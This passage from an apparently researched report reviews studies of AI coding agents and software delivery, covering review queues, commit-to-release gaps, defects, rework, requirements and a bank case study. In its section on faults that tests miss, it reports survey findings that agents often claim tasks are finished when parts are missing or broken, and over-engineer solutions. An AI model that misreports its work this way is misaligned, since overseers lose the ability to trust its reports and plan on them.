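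Chen and Stratton found no evidence that firms completed the same number of issues but made each one bigger. They used a statistical model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average did not change. Some firms may have used part of the gain to employ fewer engineers. The estimates for agents rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but engineering employment is harder to measure and could have fallen by up to 13.8%.

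Chen and Stratton attribute most of the loss to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In their model of software production, AI affects both the amount of code and its quality. If more of the code needs correction, each pull request takes longer to review while the number of pull requests also rises. Review can then slow the whole firm even though reviewers work as fast as before.

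In an article about an earlier version of the study, Jellyfish reports almost the opposite, with pull requests moving through faster. This account draws partly on Jellyfish's own data and may mostly reflect older tools, but it is a reason for some caution about the review explanation.

The results also depend on the assumption that, without AI, early adopters would have followed the same path as the other firms. Chen and Stratton argue that firms adopt at different times largely because security checks, legal approval and pilots take longer at some firms, for reasons that have little to do with growth. This is plausible for firms that adopted a few months apart but less convincing for firms that never adopted. Growing firms may buy agents sooner, which would make the agents' effect look too large. Firms whose projects are running late may buy agents to catch up, which would make the effect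 look too small.

However, the main finding is the gap between coding and finished work, and most such biases would affect both alike. A bias could create that gap only if something slowed the completion of work at the adopting firms without slowing their coding. A reorganization at the same time as adoption could do this at one firm, but it is unlikely to have happened at enough of the 718 to explain the result. The assumption therefore affects the size of each estimate more than the conclusion that much of the gain disappears.

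### From commits to releases on GitHub

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a larger coding gain, and a larger loss, in public code. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. A comparison with current non-adopters would have been less reliable, because many of them may use AI without leaving a trace.

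The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for autocomplete (an early kind of coding assistant), agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
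| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

The large rise in lines of code matters least, since agents tend to write verbose code. The gap between the 150% rise in pull requests and the 30% rise in releases is more informative.

Developers may adopt new tools just before a busy period, when their commits would have risen anyway. Demirer and colleagues tested this with two tools that don't use AI. Subscribers to a paid GitHub plan had no lasting rise in commits, and developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, had a 23% rise. Both results are far below the 109% rise for supervised agents, so busy periods can explain only a small part of that gain.

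The headline figures of 180% and 30% are still easy to misread because each is a sum of effects on different groups, and the autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022, three years before the others. The figures also average each person's percentage gain, which gives casual programmers as much weight as full-time ones. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another goes from 40 to 44, the average gain is 55%, but their total commits rise by only 14%. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active, who are probably more like the staff of a commercial project.

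The release figure covers only developers who had made a release in the weeks before they adopted the tool, because a percentage gain can't be calculated from zero. It leaves out anyone who published a first program thanks to an agent, so the true gain in releases may be larger.

### A model of the loss at each stage

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and the effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

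(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is the weight on the previous stage's output. The exponent of −3 means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. The researchers chose both values to fit the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing code.

Autocomplete users changed 3.28 times as many lines. Putting this into the formula predicts 1.54 times as many changed files (1.51 measured). Repeating the calculation for the later stages predicts 1.30 times as many commits (1.36 measured), 1.19 times as many pull requests (1.11 measured), 1.13 times as many projects (1.14 measured) and 1.09 times as many releases (1.10 measured). The predictions fit the measurements fairly well.

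If code became free and unlimited, the term with A in the formula would vanish, and the number of changed files would rise by a factor of only 1.59. Releases, at the end of the chain, would rise by 9.5%, compared with 9.1% for ordinary autocomplete. Further improvements in writing code would barely increase releases if people still had to do the same work at every later stage.

This calculation is too pessimistic as a forecast because it keeps human effort at each stage fixed, whereas a team that spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. Agents also help with the later stages, for example by summarizing changes for reviewers. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice what the formula allows for a tool that only writes code. The researchers call the model highly stylized, and its reasonable fit is not very strong evidence because it has two adjustable values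 and five results to match. Its main lesson, that a tool helps more if it speeds up the stages closest to release, does not depend on the exact numbers.

### How waiting time grows in a review queue

Review can delay a project well before reviewers run out of time. The following numbers are an illustration, not data. They use the simplest model of a queue, in which changes arrive at random, some take longer to review than others, and a single reviewer takes them in order. The average time from submission to the end of review, in days, is then

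1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where both quantities are changes per day. With a capacity of 10 and 7 arrivals, a change takes a third of a day, or 2 hours 40 minutes of an eight-hour day. If agents raise arrivals by 23%, as Chen and Stratton found, 8.6 changes arrive each day and the average time rises to 0.71 days, or about 5 hours 40 minutes. It has more than doubled, although the reviewer still has some free time. If each review also takes 10% longer, capacity falls to 9.1 and the average time rises to about two days.

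For a reviewer with plenty of spare time, the same increase, from 3 changes arriving a day to 3.7, would add only about eight minutes per change.

Longer waits for review can make a feature late even when the coding goes faster. Suppose a feature needs 20 changes, each building on the one before. Without agents, each change takes a day to write, and with 7 changes arriving for review each day, the feature takes about 27 days. With agents, each change takes 0.81 days to write and 0.71 days to get through review, so the feature takes just over 30 days. If the changes don't depend on each other, the waits overlap and the feature may well finish earlier than before.

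Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks* reports such waits at the company, where the median time to a first review rose from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to more than 16 hours in May 2026. The number of pull requests had grown, their size had increased 2.5 times, and engineers regularly split one project into a stack of 20 of them. These are one company's own figures, but they are roughly what one would expect when reviewers are close to capacity.

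Code review also takes up the author's time. Bhati cites a figure from Google, where authors spend about 60 minutes actively working on a change after sending it for review. At that rate, a developer who went from 21 pull requests a month to 44 would spend an extra 23 hours a month on this work, though agents can presumably do some of it.

However, a queue alone does not explain why Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in completed issues. If reviewers keep up on average, 23% more pull requests should eventually lead to 23% more merged ones. Completed issues would fail to rise only if reviewers reach their capacity, more changes go back for rewriting, or the additional pull requests don't complete additional issues. The rise in revisions supports the second explanation, and the others may contribute too. A queue alone can still hurt a project with a deadline, because a late change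 delays the launch even if the team's total output is higher.

### Whether AI can take over code review

Companies could shorten the queue by letting AI review the code. In the illustration, if an AI reviewer handled 30% of the 8.6 daily changes on its own, the human reviewer would get 6 a day. The average time for those would fall to a quarter of a day, shorter than before agents.

The firm that He and colleagues studied did something similar. Pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with at least one comment written by a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

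This made the firm faster overall but did not speed up careful review. Before volume increased, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still 73 hours in 2026. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month.

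Agents may not have caused reviews to become lighter. Awan (2026) studied 669 developers on 103 projects and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. But the same happened on projects without agents, so Awan attributes the change to a wider trend. Developers on those projects could still have used AI privately, which would make the two groups more similar than they seem.

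Some agents create more review work than others. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents and found that pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent typically need several human reviews each. Those from Claude Code were about eight times the median size of the other groups and waited longer for a first review. For some agents, reviews by bots already outnumber reviews by people.

Imbue (2026), an AI company, had AI systems review code that other AI systems had written. In some tasks, the review found mistakes that a second attempt then fixed. Other suggestions were sensible but did not change the test results, and Imbue warns that AI review can make correct code worse.

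Automatic tests cannot replace reviewers either. METR (2026) asked maintainers of several projects to judge agents' solutions to programming problems, and the maintainers would have rejected many that passed the tests. They would have accepted only 68% of the original human solutions, so a rejection does not always mean the code is bad. METR adds that better instructions might get more of the agents' work accepted.

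A harder problem is that an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code. Bhati suggests matching the checks to the risk, so that a change to a help page needs very little checking, while a change to the payment system needs independent tests and a person's approval. This seems sensible, and it would save most of the reviewers' time if most changes are low-risk. If lighter review lets more faults into the finished product, though, fixing them would use up some of the time saved.

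### Gains that arrive late or go uncounted

The missing gains may need more time to appear. At the firm with the doubling target, output barely moved when the target was announced, rose about 12% when a developer started using AI, and took ten months to reach the target. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, about a year after supervised agents became widely available, and a large epic can take months. He et al. also point to the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only after companies reorganized their work around them.

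Researchers disagree about why the gain from AI grows. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code soon after its release and found that their gain rose sharply once a much better model, Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025. They conclude that better models matter more than practice. In a study by He and colleagues, output rose with a developer's accumulated use of AI, and AI users gained no more than non-users after any of three model releases. The comparison with non-users is weak, though, because few developers still worked without AI by then. If better models are the main cause, companies will get much of the gain by waiting, but they will have to change how they work if practice matters more.

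Better models may also ease the later bottlenecks directly. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the GitHub study's researchers expect this. The difference between autocomplete and agents in their data supports the expectation, but it does not show how quickly the remaining gap will close.

Jellyfish suggests another reason for the delay: many companies use AI mainly for low-risk work such as old bugs and maintenance. Developers may also spend the time they save on better tests or on tidying up the code. Both could be useful without increasing the number of completed epics.

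Counting releases can also hide real gains. A team that publishes a new version every two weeks makes 26 releases a year, however much each one contains. In the GitHub data, commits rose to about 2.8 times their earlier level and releases to 1.3 times, so the average release may contain roughly twice as many commits as before. Some of the apparently lost output could be in these larger releases. This objection is weaker for Chen and Stratton, who counted issues and checked that the issues had not grown.

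App stores offer a rough test of whether the extra software has value. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not increase. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Most of the additional apps seem to have had almost no users.

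That is evidence against a large hidden gain in consumer apps, where thousands of products compete for the same people's attention. It is much weaker evidence about software that a company builds for its own staff, who have to use a new payroll system. The GitHub study does not cover such internal software, but many of the projects in the data on overruns are internal.

### Overruns, deadlines and cancellations

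None of the four field studies includes cost overruns, on-time delivery or cancellations among its main results. They measure how much software people produced with and without AI, but not how the result compared with the plan, so any conclusion they support about overruns is indirect.

Of these measures, the number of completed epics is the closest to a count of finished software. A company usually decides on an epic in advance and closes it when the whole feature is done, so the count reflects time spent waiting, reviewing and fitting the parts together. The number of pull requests can rise while a feature remains unfinished, and a release can go out on schedule without the feature in it.

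Epics are still a poor substitute for a record of budgets and deadlines. A firm that completes ten epics a quarter may deliver all ten late. Firms also differ in how much work they count as one epic, and some may close an epic when they abandon it. Above all, an average across hundreds of firms cannot show whether agents prevent the rare disasters that raise the average overrun.

These results suggest that planners who count pull requests could overestimate the speedup and set their estimates too low. Suppose a manager sees pull requests rise by 23%, assumes that features will arrive 23% faster, and plans 41 weeks for work that used to take 50. If the output of finished features rises by 12%, the most that Chen and Stratton's estimates allow, the work takes 45 weeks and finishes about 10% late. If output does not rise at all, the work still takes 50 weeks and finishes 23% late.

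## Defects, rework and maintenance

Code that an agent writes quickly can delay a project weeks later, when somebody finds a fault in it. Open-source projects have tended to accumulate more complex code after adopting AI tools, and people who rely more on AI report more releases that go wrong. It is less clear whether agents put more defects into finished software. Most of the evidence is about tools from 2025 or earlier, and none of it measures the effect on a project's budget or launch date.

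### Rework before launch and maintenance after it

Suppose an agent writes the part of a payroll system that calculates overtime. The code looks reasonable, the tests pass and a reviewer approves it. Six weeks later the team connects it to the time sheets and finds that the code treats a night shift as two short days instead of one long day. By then other code relies on the calculation. Nobody on the team wrote the faulty part, so whoever fixes it must first figure out how it was supposed to work.

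Repairing a fault before launch is rework, which adds to the overrun unless the planners allowed for it. Repairing a fault found after launch is maintenance, which usually comes out of a different budget. A team can therefore meet its budget by launching faulty software and leaving someone else to pay for the repairs. An agent that lets a team launch sooner could reduce measured overruns while raising the total cost of the system.

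Suppose that without agents a project needs 400 changes, 5% of them contain a fault that gets past review, and each fault takes two days to fix. Rework then takes 8 person-weeks, assuming five-day weeks. Suppose also that with agents the team makes 23% more changes with the same share of faults, but each fault takes four days to fix because the code is unfamiliar. Rework rises to almost 20 person-weeks. The increase of about 12 person-weeks would offset more than half of the 20 that the agent saved in the earlier example of a 100-person-week project.

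Agents can also speed up repairs, though. If an agent can navigate the unfamiliar code and cut the average repair to one day, rework falls to about 5 person-weeks, less than before. The often-quoted fiftyfold penalty for late repairs is probably much too high, but even a fourfold increase matters in this example. Rework adds to the agent's savings if repairs average one day, but cancels most of them if repairs average four.

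### Google's surveys of delivery speed and instability

DORA, a research group at Google, runs a yearly survey of people who work in software. The survey measures throughput, which is how quickly and how often a team puts changes into use, and instability, which is how often those changes go wrong. One measure of instability is the change failure rate, the share of changes that make the service worse and need repair. Another is the rework rate, the share of releases that are unplanned fixes for bugs users noticed. The rework rate covers software already in use, so it is closer to maintenance than to rework before launch.

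In the 2024 survey, every 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. In Google's *2025 State of AI Assisted Software Development*, which had nearly 5,000 respondents, those who had adopted AI more fully reported higher throughput but still reported more instability.

That reading is plausible but goes a little beyond the data. Each survey compares different people at one moment, so it cannot show that AI caused the difference. The AI adoption score also includes how much respondents trust AI's output, and people who trust a tool may judge its results kindly. This possible bias makes the favourable findings less convincing. It also makes the rise in instability harder to dismiss, since the people reporting it were those most inclined to like AI.

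Google found no evidence that instability did less harm where AI adoption was higher. It was testing the argument that instability matters less if AI also helps teams repair their mistakes quickly. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout.

Teams can be both fast and stable. Nearly 40% of the survey's respondents belonged to two groups that combined good throughput with low instability. The survey does not show whether AI contributed to this, but Google attributes much of the difference between teams to their testing, release procedures and culture. Thorough automatic tests and small releases let a team catch bad changes early, and a team with neither will probably just produce bad changes faster.

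The survey provides little evidence about today's agents, because 61% of respondents had never used AI in a mode where it works largely unsupervised. Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is newer but relies on the same survey data. It describes a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking AI's code, and an "instability tax", the time they spend dealing with failures. Google expects the rise in instability to be temporary, as teams learn to use the tools and improve their testing. Google may be right, but the link between AI use and instability appeared in both years of surveys.

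The same report argues that developers gain more time from AI than they lose to instability, because AI had a larger measured effect on individual effectiveness than on instability. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because both effects are on a standardized scale, which shows how large a difference is relative to the usual spread of answers, not how many hours it represents. A small increase in instability could waste more hours than a large increase in how effective people feel saves.

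The report includes a sample calculation based on assumed inputs. A company goes from 50 releases a year to 56, and its change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. Each failure takes four hours to repair, at $100,000 an hour, so the yearly cost of failures rises from $1 million to about $1.34 million. The six extra features bring in almost $1 million, and the additional failures offset about a third of that. None of this would appear in a project's overrun, because it all happens after launch.

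### Warnings and complexity in open-source projects

Researchers can measure code directly instead of asking people about it. A static-analysis tool examines code without running it and warns about patterns that often cause trouble, such as a value that the program never uses. It can also score complexity, which rises with the number of branches and nested conditions a reader must track. Warnings and high complexity are signs that the next change could take longer, but they aren't counts of defects, since a warning may be harmless and complex code may work perfectly.

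*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, the editor most developers used in METR's first trial, with 1,380 similar projects that never had a Cursor settings file. It dates each adoption by when a settings file first appeared in the project. Most adoptions were between August 2024 and March 2025.

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) used much the same method to study agents that submit their own pull requests. They separated 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 where developers already used an AI code editor. Most of these projects adopted agents in the spring and summer of 2025.

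| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 3% more* | 36% more | 3% more* |
| Lines added | 29% more | 77% more | 6% fewer* |
| Warnings | 30% more | 18% more | 19% more* |
| Complexity | 42% more | 35% more | 43% more |
| Share of duplicated lines | 7% more* | 8% more* | 1% less* |
| Share of comment lines | not measured | 4% more* | 22% more |

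An asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant.

In the first month with Cursor, commits rose by 55% and developers added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. These gains had disappeared after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

The messier code may have slowed projects down, but the effect seems too small to explain the whole slowdown. He and colleagues found that projects whose complexity or warnings rose tended to add fewer lines the following month. Their coefficients imply that a 42% rise in complexity would cut the lines added the next month by about 22%, while using Cursor would nearly triple them if nothing else changed. Complexity would have to rise by roughly 300% to cancel that gain.

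A simpler possibility is that many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped using it. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, which fits this explanation. Volunteers can drop a tool at any time, but a company that has paid for one may insist that its developers keep using it. Companies also tend to have stricter reviews and dedicated testers, so both the loss of speed and the decline in quality may differ there.

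Most of the rise in warnings seems to come from the amount of code. With project size held constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though it still raised complexity by about 9%. This is only partly reassuring for maintainers, because more code does not always mean more work done. If the agent wrote 500 lines where 200 would have been enough, the project gets extra warnings without any extra functionality.

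The results for agents depend on what the team used before. The gain in output lasted at least six months in projects where an agent was the first AI tool. If developers already had an AI editor, output rose briefly and then fell, and by the sixth month they were adding 61% fewer lines than expected. That decline is hard to interpret because these projects were larger and more popular, there were only 73 comparison projects for the 117 adopters, and developers may have finished a busy period.

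In the group with AI editors, complexity was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request. The agent cannot have caused that early rise, so part of the 43% probably reflects something else, such as heavier use of the editor or a large new feature. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that some of these early differences are a concern. Their summary figures of 18% for warnings and 39% for complexity are roughly midway between the two groups' figures, although one group is more than three times the size of the other.

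Both studies concern older tools, and better models may write simpler code. Complexity may also matter less if agents do most of the maintenance, since an agent can read a tangled file faster than a person can. That would not help much when the agent fails and a developer has to take over. At the software firm with 802 developers, output doubled but the share of code that developers later reverted did not rise. This gives some reason to doubt that more AI-written code always means more faulty code.

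### Faults that tests and reviewers miss

An agent can run tests and fix the faults they reveal, so the faults that survive are disproportionately ones that tests do not catch. A test compares what the program does with what somebody expected it to do. If an agent misreads the overtime rule and then writes both the code and the test, the code will pass the test and both will be wrong. Tests of separate parts can also pass when the parts do not work together, because each test is based on separate assumptions about what the other part will send. The payroll team would have caught its mistake earlier if somebody had thought to test with real time sheets from a night shift.

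*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent figures on how often developers run into such problems. It is based on a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026. 41% said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken, 39% often got output that was plausible but wrong, and 41% complained that agents over-engineered their solutions. Over time, 65% had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain, which suggests that the pattern in the older open-source data has not disappeared.

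Falsely reporting that a task is done is especially bad for a schedule. A manager who hears that a task will take another week can move people or warn the customer. If the agent says the task is done, the manager plans on that basis and discovers the extra week of work during integration, when several other tasks may be waiting for the result, or at worst just before launch.

Reviewers should catch some of these faults, but many struggle to keep up. In the same survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with the code that agents produce, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

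Agents can make mistakes outside the code. While working, an agent may ask to delete files, install software or change the settings of a live system, and a reviewer who reads only the finished code may see no trace of this. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, and careful code reviewers did so about as often as everyone else. Only 20% kept or checked a log of what the agent had done. If a system fails because of a setting that an agent changed last month, a team without a log may spend a long time looking for the cause in the wrong place.

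These are people's impressions, and "often" could mean once a day or once a week, so the percentages are not defect rates. The researchers excluded 251 of the 583 responses because people had finished suspiciously fast, perhaps to collect the $6 payment. They also surveyed only current users, which left out developers who had given up on agents and would probably have complained more.

The extra correction may fall mainly on senior staff. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), engineering leaders reported to the software company Atlassian that they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. The share of developers who reported saving at least ten hours a week with AI fell from 68% in 2025 to 26% in 2026. More rework could explain part of that fall, but so could different respondents or a changed baseline.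 Few people now clearly remember how long a task took without AI.

### More documentation, more testing and machine-checked proofs

In Google's 2025 survey, 59% of developers said AI had improved the quality of their code and 10% said it had made it worse. Among the agent users whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, though many found supervising them tiring. Such opinions may be unreliable, because developers in METR's first trial misjudged even whether AI was saving them time, and code quality is harder to judge than time.

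Agents may also do useful work that people tend to skip under pressure. Developers most often let agents work with little supervision on testing (53%) and documentation (51%). In open-source projects that already used an AI editor, the share of comment lines rose by 22% after the projects adopted agents. Accurate comments can help the next person understand unfamiliar code. More tests make later changes safer if they check what the customer needs, but help much less if they only record what the code already does.

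In formal verification, someone writes an exact statement of what a program must always or never do, then constructs a mathematical proof that the program satisfies it. A separate program checks every step of the proof. This offers much stronger assurance than ordinary tests, which try one input at a time, because a proof can cover all possible inputs, including ones nobody thought of.

Formal verification has been too expensive for almost any commercial project. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Agents could make it cheaper by writing the proofs, and a mistake in a proof would do little harm because the checking program would reject it. Checked proofs would be a good safeguard for code that nobody has read closely, because they do not depend on whether a reviewer found the code plausible.

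Even so, a proof covers only the property someone wrote down. If an agent proved that a payroll program could never crash with a memory error, the program could still miscalculate overtime.

Verification would probably reduce overruns most in the few components that many others depend on. In the simulation of cost overruns, a fault in the component with 75 links did far more damage than the same fault in an isolated one. A team could ask an agent to prove the important properties of its shared log-in or payment code and rely on ordinary tests for the help pages. The team would still have to decide what to prove. If the written overtime rule wrongly ends every shift at midnight, an agent could prove that the payroll system follows the rule exactly, and the night staff would still get the wrong pay.

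## Requirements, project scope and team size when code is cheap

Agents can probably help people work out what to build by making prototypes quicker to produce, and they may let smaller teams do the same work with less coordination. But when code is easy to produce, people are also tempted to build more than they planned, and agents seem to do little about the contracts, approvals and old data that delay large public projects. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, surveys and single cases, so it is more useful for identifying how agents could change a project than for estimating by how much.

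### The work that remained once coding shrank

People who build coding agents also use them heavily, so their jobs may be an early sign of what work remains when coding takes little time. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of these people at 12 organizations between February and May 2026 for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, then surveyed 80 people who do similar work. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees said agents had sped up their coding, and none said agents had slowed it down.

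They still had to gather requirements, agree on plans with other teams and deploy the software. "Writing code isn't the slow bit, it never was," one of them said. Reviewing code and evaluating whether the agents they were building behaved well had both become bigger jobs. Most software projects will need less of that evaluation because they produce software, such as a payroll system, that should do the same thing every time.

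Agents also still lacked unwritten knowledge about old code because, as one interviewee pointed out, the model cannot get that knowledge from the developer who wrote the code.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at big technology companies. People who build agents have a reason to praise them, which makes the interviewees' remarks about the remaining work more believable. Lyu and colleagues conclude that faster coding speeds up each round of work without shortening overall development. That conclusion seems too strong, because nobody timed a whole project and one interviewee reported doing in a day what used to take two to four weeks.

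### Prototypes and wrong requirements

A working prototype can reveal a wrong requirement before the team builds everything else on top of it. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) tried three ways of connecting the same programs in one day. Another starts with a deliberately vague request and decides what to build while watching the page take shape in the browser. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) recommends a more organized approach, in which agents build several different prototypes and the customer picks one before anyone settles the requirements.

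Customers may not be able to keep up, though. For *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer*, Steghöfer (2026) interviewed eight product owners at the German software firm XITASO. Product owners decide with the customer what a team should build next. Three of the eight had AI make clickable screens, sometimes during the meeting, so they could check with the customer whether a workflow made sense and whether the data for it existed. But one product owner said that "the feedback cycle with the customer cannot be accelerated at will."

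If a prototype takes two weeks to build and the customer takes two weeks to try it and respond, a team can complete three rounds in 12 weeks. If an agent cuts the building time to one day, the team can complete five. The two extra rounds are useful, but the gain is much smaller than the tenfold increase in building speed because the customer still takes two weeks to respond. Steghöfer warns that a product owner who doesn't wait for the customer's response can also commit the team to the wrong requirements sooner than before.

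AI can introduce mistakes into requirements too. At XITASO, it wrote a requirement that made users register every time they logged in. Lyu and colleagues describe a less obvious problem, in which an agent turns a vague request into a lot of plausible code and commits the developer to one interpretation before they have really chosen it.

The XITASO evidence is thin. Steghöfer is the firm's head of research, and he picked eight of its 17 product owners because they already used AI. Nobody measured whether the prototypes led to fewer late changes.

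People can also mistake a prototype for a finished product. Cito and Bork (2025), in *Lost in Code Generation*, point out that engineers used to build prototypes themselves and knew which shortcuts they had taken. Someone without engineering training may assume that a program is sound because it runs. Their example is Leonel Acevedo, who built an online service with AI without writing any code and found paying customers. Attackers then got past the subscription check and ran up charges on his accounts. Cito and Bork present this only as an anecdote.

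*Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026) reports a two-week evaluation in which AI produced screen designs and first versions quickly but often failed at the detailed work behind the screens. Many participants could not explain the code they ended up with. A quick demonstration is therefore a poor guide to how long the rest of the project will take. A sponsor who sees a booking system that appears to work after a week may not believe that the team needs another five months to connect it to the patient records, protect those records and import the old appointments.

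### One developer at a Brazilian bank

Itaú Unibanco, one of Latin America's largest private banks, planned for four engineers to spend six three-week sprints building a system that would let people without an account sign documents electronically. *One Developer Is All You Need* reports that a single engineer with AI agents delivered all five features in three sprints, in August and September 2025.

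The engineer worked in stages:

1. An agent loaded with information about the product helped to draft the requirements.
2. A second agent read all nine of the project's code repositories and turned the requirements into detailed specifications, which the engineer checked.
3. For business rules and anything users would see, the engineer supervised an agent closely and reviewed each piece of code.
4. For routine parts, such as message queues, an agent worked alone.
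5. Automatic checks blocked any feature that failed a test, and a person approved each release.

The engineer accepted 90% of the AI-written code without structural changes. The final checks found one defect, and none had appeared after release.

The study attributes most of the time saved to fewer handoffs. People could settle questions in minutes instead of waiting days for a meeting. This fits the reasoning behind Brooks's law, that larger teams spend more time on coordination.

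The project took nine person-weeks instead of the planned 72, and staff costs fell from 492,000 reais to 60,000. The plan may have been generous, though. The old team normally delivered four or five features every four sprints, so it would have needed four or five sprints for this work rather than the planned six. By that standard, the single engineer still finished in 25–40% less time than the team of four would have.

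The study's figure of 2.2 hours of effort per unit of complexity also cannot be right. The study calls this a 51% reduction from 8.93 hours, but it would be a 75% reduction. The project contained 890 units, so the engineer would have had to work about 218 hours a week. Elsewhere, the study gives 2.2 as the number of units completed per hour.

The engineer still relied on other staff. Each piece of work took 15 to 20 days to go live, and this did not get shorter as output rose, because it depended on release windows, accessibility approvals and handoffs.

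A single case can show that something is possible, but not how often it would work, and companies are less likely to publish their failed attempts. The engineer in this case was also one of the authors and had eight years' experience, four of them at the bank. Relying on one engineer also adds a risk that would not show up in nine weeks that went well. The project stops if that engineer leaves, whereas a team of four could lose one and continue more slowly. The authors would prefer two engineers and a part-time product specialist, though they have not tested this.

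Making teams smaller may not solve the coordination problems of large projects. Twenty teams of five have 200 pairs of teammates and 190 pairs of teams. Shrinking every team to two people cuts the pairs of teammates to 20 but leaves 190 pairs of teams. A project gains much more if it can also manage with eight teams, which form only 28 pairs. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) predicts that organizations will move in this direction, because each person's agents produce more work for everyone else to fit together. It suggests that five engineers with agents could match 50 without them, but this comes from a theoretical model, not data.

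Less communication is not always an improvement. In *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026), a survey of 152 people found no overall sign that teams using more AI interacted less, though some respondents said they now asked AI before a colleague. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a Harvard working paper in which open-source developers with AI moved from managing projects to writing code. That shift may save time on work one person can do alone, but on HealthCare.gov, the company that built the log-in system needed to talk more with the other companies.

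### More features and more projects

When code gets cheaper, people do things they would previously have skipped. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova et al., 2026) compared the token spending and commits of 404 JetBrains engineers over five weeks. Engineers made only about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual. The researchers estimate that up to two fifths of the spending did not vary with commits. Some of that was probably waste, and some was research, planning or experiments that never became code.

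A separate anonymous survey at the company asked people what work the agents had enabled in the past month that they would not otherwise have done. Of the 44 usable descriptions from technical staff, 36% were about work in unfamiliar code or technology, 25% about tasks that would have been put off or passed to someone else, 23% about prototypes and experiments, and 20% about internal tools. Only one of these staff said the work would have happened anyway, but more slowly.

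The question asked specifically for new work, so the 43 out of 44 answers that described it don't show how much of what people do with agents is new. When the survey asked about the agent's main value, 31% of 74 answers named speed on usual tasks. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) gives a better idea of the mix of familiar and new work. In that survey, 45% of responses described familiar work done faster, 37% described work that AI had made feasible, and 12% described new work that agents themselves create, such as directing them. These are shares of answers, not of working hours.

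New work causes an overrun only if it is added after the project's budget is approved. Suppose agents cut the work per feature by 20%, so planners lower the estimate from 100 person-weeks to 80. If the team then builds 25% more features, the project takes 100 person-weeks and overruns by 25%. The customer gets more software, but some of it may be of little use. Agents can also add to the problem without being asked. Many of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed complained of over-engineered solutions.

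It is often hard to tell whether the extra work is worthwhile. In the JetBrains survey, 59% said the week's work with an agent had produced experiments and learning but no tangible value yet. One organization in Lyu and colleagues' study went from about four million lines of AI-generated code a year to a projected 15 million a month, and could not say how much value the increase added.

Extra work can also use up time, such as evenings, that a team could otherwise use to catch up after a delay. Scientific American reports that staff at one US technology company took on more tasks and worked longer hours after adopting AI, although nobody had required them to use it. It describes another study, of more than 500 developers, in which merged pull requests rose by 27% and commits outside normal hours rose by 20%.

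### Customers who build their own software

Customers who build their own tools may get the requirements right more easily than a supplier would, because the person who needs the tool can test it the same afternoon. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) looks for signs that organizations are starting to build tools instead of buying them. The strongest sign comes from a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses, in which 32% said their organization had decided not to buy at least one product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents.

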